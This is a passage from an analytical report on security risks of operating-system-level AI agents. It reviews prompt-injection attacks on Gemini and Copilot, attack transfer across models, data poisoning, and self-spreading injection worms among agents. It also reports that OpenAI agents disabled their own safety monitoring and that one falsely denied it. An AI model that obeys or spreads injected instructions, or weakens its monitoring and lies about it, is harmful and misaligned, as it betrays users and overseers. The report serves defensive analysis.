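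Zhao and colleagues propose the labels mainly because an attacker can combine several permitted actions into a harmful one. An agent with permission to read internal data, summarise it and write a report could leak the data in the report without breaking any single rule. However, the paper presents a design and doesn't show how many everyday tasks that design would allow, and turning a vague request into precise rules is still difficult.

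App Functions on Android would suit these designs better than Computer Control. A planner can list "create a note" and "send a message" in advance, and the system can check the message's recipient. When the agent instead taps a point on the screen, the system may be unable to determine whether the tap will send a message or close a window.

### The same hijacking in an app and in the system

Researchers tried the calendar attacks on versions of Gemini with different powers, which allows a limited comparison. In the web version, a malicious invitation made Gemini delete a calendar event. On Android, an invitation could also make it open the browser or Zoom. The model's mistake was much the same, but on the phone the attacker could use other apps and the camera.

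The table extends the comparison to agents with all the powers that Google and Microsoft have described. In this scenario, an attacker has hijacked both agents with the same invitation.

| | App-level agent | System-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | The calendar and other accounts the user has connected | Also notifications, the screen, shared folders or other apps, depending on the system and the user's settings |
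| Actions it can take | Whatever the connected services allow | Also operating other apps, often where the user is already signed in |
| Ways to send data out | Its own web requests and connected services | Also any permitted app that can send or upload |
| Limits the system can set | The sandbox, and permissions the user can withdraw | Separate accounts, app lists, file and network rules, and system-drawn prompts, if the vendor applies them to its own agent |

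An app-level agent with many connected accounts can come close to the right-hand column. Microsoft 365 Copilot didn't need special access to Windows to expose an employee's files through EchoLeak. The difference between app-level and OS-level agents is largest on phones, where sandboxes isolate ordinary apps from each other.

System privileges can also weaken apps' own defences. Some apps tell people from automated programs by checking for natural finger movements and small motions of the phone. Wang and colleagues found that software controlling both touchscreen input and motion-sensor readings could fool such detectors in 77.5 per cent of events on average. Their attacker already controls the agent's privileged software, which requires much more than a malicious invitation, but an ordinary sandboxed app couldn't do the same to other apps.

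None of these attack studies tested Computer Control or Copilot Actions. The Gemini attacks may understate what a hijacked agent could now do, because they only opened apps through links, which is much less powerful than pressing buttons inside them. They also predate the safeguards that Google has promised for Android. The evidence so far suggests that an operating system can keep a hijacked agent out of files and apps that the user never gave it access to. It is much worse at protecting those the user did share, and a system-level agent is useful largely because people give it access to so many.

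## Whether one flaw reaches every device

The attacks on Gemini and Copilot each hijacked one person's assistant. They would be far more serious if the same message also worked on everyone else's. Security researchers have argued for more than 20 years, mostly about Windows, over how dangerous it is for many people to run identical software.

### The Windows monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance of the PC market, put Windows' share of the US consumer market at 94 per cent. It compared the world's PCs to a field planted with a single crop, where one disease can kill every plant. Similarly, a flaw in one Windows PC was present in nearly all the others. According to the report, worms such as Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

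The report distinguishes spare capacity from diversity. A backup generator protects a hospital because two generators rarely break down in the same hour. A backup computer protects it against random faults for the same reason, but if an attack works on both machines, only a different kind of computer would help.

Geer and colleagues also blamed Microsoft for tying its own applications closely to Windows, which made the software more complex and harder for customers to leave. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and claimed that this would "moot monoculture risk". That claim goes too far, since losing half of a country's hospital computers would still be a disaster. The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft in its American antitrust case, though it said the authors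 had reached their conclusions independently.

Few organisations followed the advice. Two years later, Geer noted in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the US Department of Homeland Security had more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software. He thought an organisation had to either embrace uniformity, so that it could manage risk consistently across identical machines, or avoid it, so that some machines would survive an attack.

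### The cost of diversity

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote a 2003 warning about software monoculture, later reconsidered it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that computers differ from each other more than potatoes of a single variety do. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because even PCs with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates.

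Diversity is also expensive, because an organisation that runs two operating systems needs experts in both. Schneier thought that a single system set up by experts was much safer than two set up by people who knew less. An attacker can enter a mixed network through whichever system is weaker. Two systems also don't provide much diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato that South American farmers grew. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems people already had.

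Bradner (2004) argued that if an organisation bought from ten vendors who shared no code, a flaw in one system would threaten only about 10 per cent of its machines. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three vendors. Phone buyers today mostly choose between two operating systems.

Participants in a 2007 workshop took a more favourable view of uniformity. Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider ran the workshop for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), which reports the findings, separates attacks that exploit bad set-up from those that exploit software bugs. A monoculture helps against bad set-up, because experts can design one configuration carefully and copy it everywhere, but it makes bugs more dangerous, because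 each one is present on every machine. The participants believed that bad set-up was the more common problem, but they had no data to confirm it.

They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its plan and to add automated diversity. This means making small random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it stores data in memory, so that an attack written for one copy crashes another instead of taking it over. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) called this combination a very sensible defence.

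Expert set-up benefits agents too, because most people won't write good security rules for an agent, and a platform vendor can write them once for everybody. Automated diversity protects ordinary software because most attacks depend on low-level details that can vary between copies without affecting what the program does. It helps agents much less, because an injected instruction in plain English depends on what the words mean, and every copy of the agent has to understand English. Randomizing the hidden markers that separate a user's words from other text might still help against attacks that imitate them, since the attacker would have to guess the markers.

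### Shared decisions

Uniformity can also do harm without an attack. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

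If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the same list. If it had made its own list, its first choice would often have been someone else, and that person would, on average, be a better hire than the second name on the shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm should use it whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires if neither used it.

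The loss disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the second name on the list is then the second-best candidate. It may also be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

Similarly, if millions of phone agents rank the same restaurant first, most of their users will find it full. But this is a nuisance compared with a hijacked phone. For system-level agents, the older worry about Windows matters more, that one cause will make many devices fail together, which engineers call correlated failure.

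### A billion devices

Suppose a billion devices each run one system-level agent. They either all run the same agent or are split among ten different agents, with 100 million devices each. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance per year of a flaw that exposes every device running it. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the ten agents' flaws are independent.

As with the three agents on 300 million phones, splitting the devices doesn't change the average loss, which is 10 million devices a year. The single agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of exposing every device. With ten agents, the chance that at least one group is exposed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. The chance that two or more groups are exposed in the same year is about 0.4 per cent, and the chance that all ten are exposed is one in 10²⁰.

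Smaller, more frequent failures are better than a rare, total one only if harm grows faster than the number of devices affected. If each exposed device costs the same to fix no matter how many others are affected, the two arrangements are equally bad.

If harm grows with the square of the number of devices exposed, exposing ten times as many does 100 times the damage. The single agent then does about nine times as much harm on average as the ten. Two agents with half a billion devices each would do about half as much harm as one. That is a larger benefit than Schneier's remark about two systems suggests, but much smaller than the benefit of having ten.

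If harm grows more slowly than the number of devices affected, diversity among systems increases the total harm. A criminal gang that suddenly had access to a billion people's bank accounts could probably empty only a small fraction of them before the banks reacted. Ten smaller incidents in different years would give the gang more time with each group of victims.

Harm probably grows faster than the number of devices when a failure affects the things people would use to recover from it. Someone whose phone stops working can borrow a colleague's, unless the colleague's phone has failed too. A bank can replace cards for 100,000 customers much more easily than for all its customers at once. Geer and colleagues also thought the risk was growing faster than the number of computers. But they reasoned partly from rules of thumb about how a network's value increases with its number of users, and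 didn't measure the damage from real attacks.

The assumption that the agents' risks are independent matters a great deal. In the table below, part of each agent's 1 per cent risk comes from a weakness that all ten share. The average number of exposed devices is about 10 million a year in every row.

| Share of each agent's risk that comes from the common weakness | Chance of exposing at least one group | Chance of exposing all ten | Average harm if it grows with the square (single agent = 1) |
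|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | Almost zero | 0.11 |
| A tenth | 8.7% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.55 |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1 |

If ten agents share a tenth of their risk, the chance that all of them fail rises from practically nothing to one in 1,000 each year. If they share all of it, they fail together, just as a single agent would.

The same calculation can include the loss of quality that diversity may bring. Suppose that ten companies with smaller security teams build weaker agents, each with a 2 per cent yearly risk. The average number of exposed devices doubles to 20 million. But if harm grows with the square of the number of exposed devices and the flaws are independent, the ten agents still do less harm than the single one until each has a yearly risk of about 6 per cent. Diversity can therefore justify a fairly large loss of quality, provided the agents fail independently.

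### Attacks that work on several models

The best evidence on shared weaknesses comes from a competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, hide this from the user. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

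The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models didn't transfer to robust ones. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to hijack, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

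Diversity therefore seems to protect much better against crude attacks than against good ones. If the ten agents in the example shared weaknesses to the same extent, an attack that beat the most robust agent would, on average, also beat four to seven of the other nine.

One attack template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 versions. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the template exploits something common to how developers train models to follow instructions.

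These results may overstate how far attacks transfer in practice. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email would have neither advantage. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others. The sample was small, at 44 attacks. The models are now outdated, and a new version from the same company can behave quite differently. The saved attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

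An attacker could write a separate injection for each agent instead of finding one that works on all of them. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained language models to write injections on a set of GitHub tasks. The trained attackers also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, and against models they hadn't practised on. They also worked on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used to test CaMeL, although there each attacker faced a model it had trained against. Once someone has an attacker like this, writing separate attacks for ten agents takes much less work, even if the agents share no weakness.

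### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to make similar mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

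Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes would also match more often than chance. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A regulator that counts brand names could therefore overestimate how diverse a market is.

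*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have been rejected by all of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent were. Some of that agreement is reasonable, since sensible recruiters would also agree that certain applicants don't suit a job. But the result suggests that using different models produces much less variety than their number implies.

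The studies don't directly measure security. A model can get a history question wrong because its training data contained a common error, whereas an injection exploits its tendency to follow instructions. The studies make shared weaknesses more plausible, but the competition is much better evidence that they exist.

### Apple's models and Google's

The AI in the two main phone systems is not entirely separate. According to a joint statement published in January by Google (2026), the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple later described a looser connection than this wording, which could be read to mean that Siri AI would simply be Gemini under another name.

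By June, Apple had built a family of five models in collaboration with Google. Apple's Amar Subramanya said the company had trained them on its own data and refined them with outputs from Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can pass on behavior as well as knowledge, so Apple's models may have picked up some of Gemini's weaknesses. But Apple also trained them in its own way and put its own software around them, so an attack designed for Gemini could easily fail against them.

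Subramanya was describing four of the five models. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud and handles Apple's most demanding work, including agents' tool use. An attacker would most want to hijack this model because its work most resembles a system-level agent's. An outage or intrusion in Google's cloud could also affect both companies' assistants even if their models shared no flaw, though Apple says this server system has the same privacy guarantees as its others.

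### Why one attack may not reach everyone

Even a single brand of agent isn't the same on every device. Apple has two models that run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion, uses between 1 and 4 billion of them at a time, and needs Apple's most capable chips. An injection tested on a new iPhone might therefore fail on an older one.

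This variety is limited, though. Apple specialised all of its models from a common foundation, so they may share the same flaws. Demanding requests from different devices also go to the same server models, so differences between phones offer little protection for the tasks where hijacking would do the most damage.

Attacks also succeed only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though the Claude and GPT models followed them again in at least half of the repeat tests. Conventional software exploits are usually more reliable. But an attacker can easily send more messages. If each attempt independently has a 50 per cent chance of working, three messages give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³).

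Users' circumstances vary too. The calendar attack on Gemini worked only if the user had connected a calendar and asked about it. Some people have no banking app on their phone, and others haven't let the agent use theirs. Schneier thought this kind of variety had limited the Storm worm.

Differences between devices may protect agents less than they protected PCs, because an agent can adapt an instruction to the device it is on. This flexibility makes the agent useful to its owner, but it also saves an attacker much of the work of tailoring an attack to each victim. Someone writing a traditional program to steal tax returns has to know what the files are called and where people keep them. An attacker who injects an instruction can ask for the latest tax return and leave the agent to find it. In his second attack on Gemini, Yair didn't need to know the names of the victim's contacts because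 Gemini supplied them.

One injection is therefore unlikely to hijack every device at once, but an attack that worked on one device in 20 would still expose 50 million out of a billion.

### A faulty update

A failure at the software's supplier can reach devices much more uniformly than an injection can. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which looks for attacks on business computers. Falcon has deep access to the operating system, so a mistake in it could crash the whole machine, although it is neither an AI agent nor part of Windows.

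The update contained data describing suspicious behaviour that Falcon should look for. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release had a bug and let a bad one through. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Macs and Linux machines, so in this case a mixture of operating systems did protect people.

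Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The damage was still widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. An agent on 8 million hospital and airline computers could likewise do more harm than one on 100 million home PCs. The billion-device example doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every device equally.

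Recovery took much longer than the mistake itself. Customers brought many machines back within hours, but it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). When an organisation's technicians have to repair thousands of computers at once, each one takes longer to restore, which suggests that harm can grow faster than the number of devices.

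CrowdStrike had tested changes to Falcon's program code more cautiously than changes to its data files, released them in stages, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It treated the data files differently because they weren't code and had to go out quickly, and it promised to release them gradually only after the outage. Agents depend on similar material, such as the standing instructions a vendor gives the model and the filters that look for injections. A change to a few sentences of instructions may seem too minor for a full test, but it could alter what the agent does on every device.

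### Stolen keys and poisoned data

An attacker could also deliberately send a harmful update to many devices at once, as CrowdStrike did by accident. Devices accept an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, which the vendor creates with a secret key. Someone who stole that key could sign a malicious version of the agent, and devices would treat it as genuine. The thief would still need a way to deliver it, such as breaking into the vendor's update servers.

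An attacker who stole the key that signs operating-system updates could already take control of the devices, so building an agent into the system adds little to the damage. The agent adds more risk if the vendor updates it separately and guards the key for those updates less carefully. If the model runs in the cloud, an intruder on the vendor's servers might not need a key at all, because changing the model there would affect every user without any update to their devices.

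Poisoned training data would be harder to notice. Developers train models on text that includes public web pages, and an attacker can publish pages designed to teach a model harmful behavior. The model might behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then follow whatever instructions come after it. Every copy of that model would have the same hidden flaw, and changing the apps or settings on one phone wouldn't remove it. The poison might also enter several competing models, because companies collect much of the same public text, and distillation could carry it from one model to another. All ten brands of agent in the billion-device example could therefore share the flaw.

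### Misbehaviour that the model has learned

A model can also develop bad behavior in training that nobody intended. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent incidents in which its agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to do so, and one later falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

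Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe. They show that an agent can weaken a safeguard without an attacker telling it to. However, they didn't involve system-level agents on customers' devices, and two cases are little evidence of how often agents behave like this.

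If the tendency is in the model, every device that runs the model has it. Unlike the machines hit by CrowdStrike's update, these devices wouldn't all fail at once, because the behaviour appears only when a task provokes it. A sudden collapse is therefore less likely, but the problem is harder to recognise. A vendor might see a few odd incidents a day across a billion devices and take them for unrelated bugs. It would be even less likely to connect them if the agents had also switched off the reports it relied on.

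## Whether injected instructions can spread from user to user

An injected instruction could spread from user to user if it made each hijacked agent send it to other people's agents. CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, reached every affected computer directly from the company's servers.

Suppose a stranger sends Anna an email containing a hidden instruction. Her agent reads the email while summarising her inbox and follows the instruction, which might be to collect her invoices and then copy the instruction into messages to her contacts. Ben is one of those contacts, and when his agent reads Anna's message, it does the same with his invoices and contacts. The attacker sends only one email, and everyone after Anna receives the instruction from someone they know.

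An injected instruction keeps spreading only if each agent reads the message, obeys it, copies the instruction accurately enough that it still works, and sends it to someone whose agent will also read it. Copying can fail because language models tend to summarise and reword. An agent may keep the attacker's demand but drop the instruction to pass it on.

Computer worms have spread like this for decades, as program code. In November 1988 the Morris worm broke into several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, through bugs in network programs and weak passwords. Slammer, in January 2003, fitted into a single network packet and infected roughly 75,000 machines, most of them within about ten minutes. It worked the same way on every vulnerable machine and didn't need anyone to read anything. A self-spreading injection would be slower and less reliable, since each agent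 has to come across the text and may ignore it, but it wouldn't need a bug in the code.

### Early demonstrations

In 2024, researchers built the first working examples of injected instructions that spread between users. One of these, Morris II, by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, targeted email assistants that automatically store incoming mail in a searchable database and consult it when they draft new messages. When an assistant retrieved a malicious email from the database, it included a copy in the new draft, which carried it to the next person.

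Two other projects from that year, both described in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), used agents that talk to each other directly. In Agent Smith, researchers put a doctored image into one agent's memory, and it spread as agents met in pairs in simulations of up to a million agents. Prompt Infection did much the same with text, among agents that exchange messages as part of their work.

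These experiments showed that the cycle could work, but in very favourable conditions. Morris II relied on a simplified email assistant whose database did part of the copying. In the other two experiments, the agents were in constant contact, whereas two people's phone assistants normally exchange only the contents of their owners' messages and files.

Johann Rehberger, whose blog documented 10 of the 11 attacks on commercial products discussed earlier, used real coding agents. In August 2025 he reported more than two dozen flaws in such agents to their makers. He combined several of these flaws in AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that moved through code repositories, where programmers store and share their projects. A hijacked agent added the injection to its owner's other repositories, where colleagues' agents would read it. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger (2025) wrote that this "could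 have led to an AI Virus". He demonstrated the route but gave no rate of spread.

### Worms among OpenClaw agents

The most detailed test of a worm so far is in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a closed network and infected the first agent themselves. In a simulated group chat, that agent then tried to persuade another to add the attacker's instructions to its own settings file. OpenClaw loads this file every time it starts, so the instructions survived a restart.

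The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the second agent stored the instructions, ran the attacker's command after restarting, and then passed the instructions on during an ordinary conversation. The last column shows the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. It is the success rate multiplied by five, the number of other agents the researchers assumed each agent would meet per cycle. An outbreak grows if the reproduction number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

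| Model | Stored the instructions | Ran the command | Passed them on | All three | Reproduction number with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 2.0 |

The reproduction numbers depend as much on the assumed five contacts per cycle as on the measured success rates. With one contact per cycle, every model in the table would have a reproduction number below 1. But the calculation may understate the spread for a given number of contacts, because an agent can pass the instructions on without running the attacker's command. Kimi-K2.5 passed them on in 55 per cent of trials, which would give a reproduction number of about 2.75 with five contacts.

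Success also depended on how the instructions were passed on. Recommending a malicious skill from OpenClaw's marketplace worked 82 per cent of the time across the five models, compared with 55 per cent for sending the instructions as text and 51 per cent for sending a link to a web page. In separate tests of chains of up to five agents, the skill route reached 4.8 agents on average and the text route reached 3.0. Each agent that retyped the text made it vaguer and less commanding, until the next agent no longer treated it as an instruction it had to follow.

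Zhang, Wei and colleagues then tried several defences on four of the models. Warnings in the agent's instructions cut the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent at best. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the attacker's command but hardly affected the spread, so agents still passed on the worm as what the researchers call "asymptomatic carriers". OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes to the settings file vanished at the end of the session. Yet none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. This is good evidence for the platform vendors' view that protections should be on by default.

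The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly than the one in their test network, because real group chats are busier and a person might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its settings. They didn't test any model from OpenAI, Google or Apple.

A worm may not need everyone to use the same agent. An adapted version of AgentWorm succeeded in 57 per cent of trials on Hermes Agent, which a different group developed independently. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, passed an injection between different agent frameworks in a single three-hop chain, without adapting it to each framework and with no human involvement after the first message. The agents checked their task lists on a schedule, so an instruction stored there ran again without anyone asking. But the agents had to share a messaging channel, and turning off messaging stopped the spread. The study gives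 few exact rates, and the two models it names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old.

### Spread through shared files

Agents can also infect each other without exchanging messages if their owners share files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households in which each person had a private assistant running on OpenClaw. One person's assistant read a poisoned document and stored its instruction in long-term memory. When the owner later asked for a new report, the assistant included the instruction in it. The owner sent the report to a colleague, whose assistant read it.

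The researchers ran this in 36 settings with three to 12 people each. By the end, the attacker's goal had reached 38 per cent of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent of those using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two other models in between. In simulations with 30 people and three poisoned documents, it reached 60 to 80 per cent of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. Assistants infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Unlike the figures for AgentWorm, these reproduction numbers come from counting infections, but the researchers designed the pattern of file sharing.

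Assistants that read an infected file adopted the goal between 69 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The main limit on the spread was how often assistants came across such a file. About half the infected assistants infected no others, while the fifth that spread the goal most caused 69 per cent of infections. Files also lasted longer than conversations. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it, so clearing one assistant's memory wouldn't have ended the outbreak.

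In the main version of the attack, infected assistants had to send each new file to a server the attacker controlled, which put a clean copy of the instruction back in. This kept the instruction from degrading as it spread, but a system that lets agents contact only approved servers would stop this version. Finding a working attack was also expensive. It took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

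### Evidence from outside the experiments

According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI discovered self-spreading injections in June 2026 during training that used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to make GPT-5.6 more robust. In the simplest example, the user asked the assistant to answer an email about a training session. An instruction hidden in the email made the assistant reply in another language and include the whole original email, which carried the instruction with it. Other examples spread through files or Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI had set GPT-Red the goal of making the model repeat the injection, so the examples don't show that such text arises by chance.

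OpenAI reported no sign of these injections in real incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments, and it plans to train future models to resist them, according to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 ran a more alarming headline, *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词*, which suggests that models may already have planted such prompts across the web. The article relies partly on a remark that the American politician Andrew Yang attributed to an unnamed laboratory head. The OpenAI report it cites as support describes only what happened in training.

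Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence from a real network. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) estimated a reproduction number of 1.09 for prompt injection there. That number measures how mentions of injection spread between Moltbook communities, so a value above 1 does not establish that there was a slowly growing outbreak. It would include an agent that warned others about injections but miss one that silently obeyed an injection.

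Criminals have also used AI tools in malware that spreads by ordinary means. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, with code that ran on developers' machines and prompted any AI assistant it found there to search for passwords and keys. A month later, the Shai-Hulud worm used conventional code to spread itself through stolen developer accounts, without manipulating any AI agent. Criminals also uploaded password-stealing skills to OpenClaw's marketplace, and people installed them. All three attacks did real damage, but none used an injection that passed from one person's agent to another's.

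### Working out the reproduction number

A simple multiplication shows what would have to be true for an injection to spread among phone users. Suppose a hijacked agent can message 50 contacts. Of these, 40 per cent use the same agent, and 30 per cent of those have it set to read messages without being asked. An agent that reads the message has a 10 per cent chance of obeying it and sending it on. The reproduction number is then

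50 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6

and the outbreak dies out. If 80 per cent of contacts use the same agent, the number doubles to 1.2 and the outbreak grows. With these inputs, the threshold is a share of two-thirds. If the agent then needs its user's approval before it sends anything, and one user in ten gives it, 1.2 falls to 0.12.

An outbreak that dies out can still do harm. If each compromised agent compromises 0.6 others on average, the expected total is 2.5 times the number the attacker hijacked directly (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). Someone who hijacked 10,000 agents with ordinary spam would therefore end up with about 25,000. With an average of 0.12, the total would be only about 11,400.

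The example assumes that the injection works on only one brand of agent. Suppose instead that the other 60 per cent of contacts use rival agents, which read as many messages but obey the injected instructions half as often. The reproduction number rises from 0.6 to 50 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.05, just enough for the outbreak to grow. Obeying half as often is a plausible assumption, because the attacks that beat the most robust model in Gray Swan's competition worked on the other models about half the time or more. Dividing the market among several agents therefore slows a worm much less if the agents share weaknesses.

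An average number of contacts can also be misleading. Suppose nine people in ten have 20 contacts and the tenth has 320, which still averages 50. If messages travel at random along these connections, 64 per cent of them lead to the person with 320. An agent compromised through a contact then has 212 contacts on average, and the reproduction number is about 2.5 instead of 0.6. Overlap between people's contacts would reduce the spread, because families and colleagues mostly know each other and many copies would arrive at agents that are already compromised.

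The table shows where each input stands.

| Input | Value in the example | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts who get the message | 50 | Not measured. *AgentWorm* assumes five per cycle. |
| Share with the same agent | 40% or 80% | Vendors publish numbers of devices, which don't show how many people use the agent. |
| Share whose agent reads unprompted | 30% | Not measured. In the calendar attacks on Gemini, the user first had to ask about their events. |
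| Chance of obeying and forwarding | 10% | Measured in laboratories only. In *AgentWorm*, 55 to 95% of agents passed the instructions on, after up to three attempts. |
| Share of users who approve sending | 10% | Not measured. |

The chance that an agent obeys is thus the only input that experiments have tested directly, and the results vary widely. Participants in Gray Swan's competition hijacked agents in 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, and they didn't have to make the agent forward anything. In the worm experiments, researchers used instructions they had refined for the purpose, often against less robust models. The invented 10 per cent lies between the two sets of results, but a real attack on Gemini or Siri AI could fall well outside that range.

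### What the operating system changes

Building the agent into the operating system could raise three of the five inputs. More of the owner's contacts are likely to have an agent that comes with the phone than one they each have to install. The agent may also be able to reach every messaging app on the phone, where an app-level agent might have only an email account. It could then send messages to friends on WhatsApp, colleagues on Slack and old acquaintances in an email address book.

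The biggest factor in whether injected instructions spread may be whether the agent reads messages in the background. If an assistant opens a message only when its user asks, a worm has few chances to spread, and the user is there to notice something odd. If an unprompted feature such as Google's Magic Cue reads a new message, the agent may process the injection before the user has read it. To spread the injection, the agent must also send it, and a background feature that can only suggest replies can't do that until the user accepts one.

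The same central position also lets the platform vendor try to stop an outbreak without having to recognise the injection. The operating system could show its own confirmation prompt before an agent sends a message, and limit how many people an agent can write to in an hour. It could also label messages that an agent wrote, so that other agents don't read them automatically.

Filtering the text would work best where one system handles all of it. A company that runs the model in the cloud could notice near-identical instructions in thousands of users' requests, a pattern no single app developer would see. Encrypted services such as Signal can't scan messages for a worm. A filter on the recipient's device could, but it would need the kind of access Signal objects to.

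Screening what an agent stores may be easier than screening everything it reads. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an off-the-shelf classifier checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones. However, the researchers hadn't designed their instructions to get past this filter.

Requiring approval would probably reduce the spread less than calculated. The figure of 0.12 applies if the agent sends extra messages that its owner didn't ask for, which most people would refuse. In the file-sharing experiments and OpenAI's email example, the instruction was inside something the user wanted to send. A person who has just asked for a reply will usually approve it, unless they read it closely enough to spot the addition. If nine users in ten approved, the reproduction number would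 fall only from 1.2 to 1.08. However, an instruction that spreads only through messages users meant to send reaches fewer people, and does so more slowly.

### Contagion without an attacker

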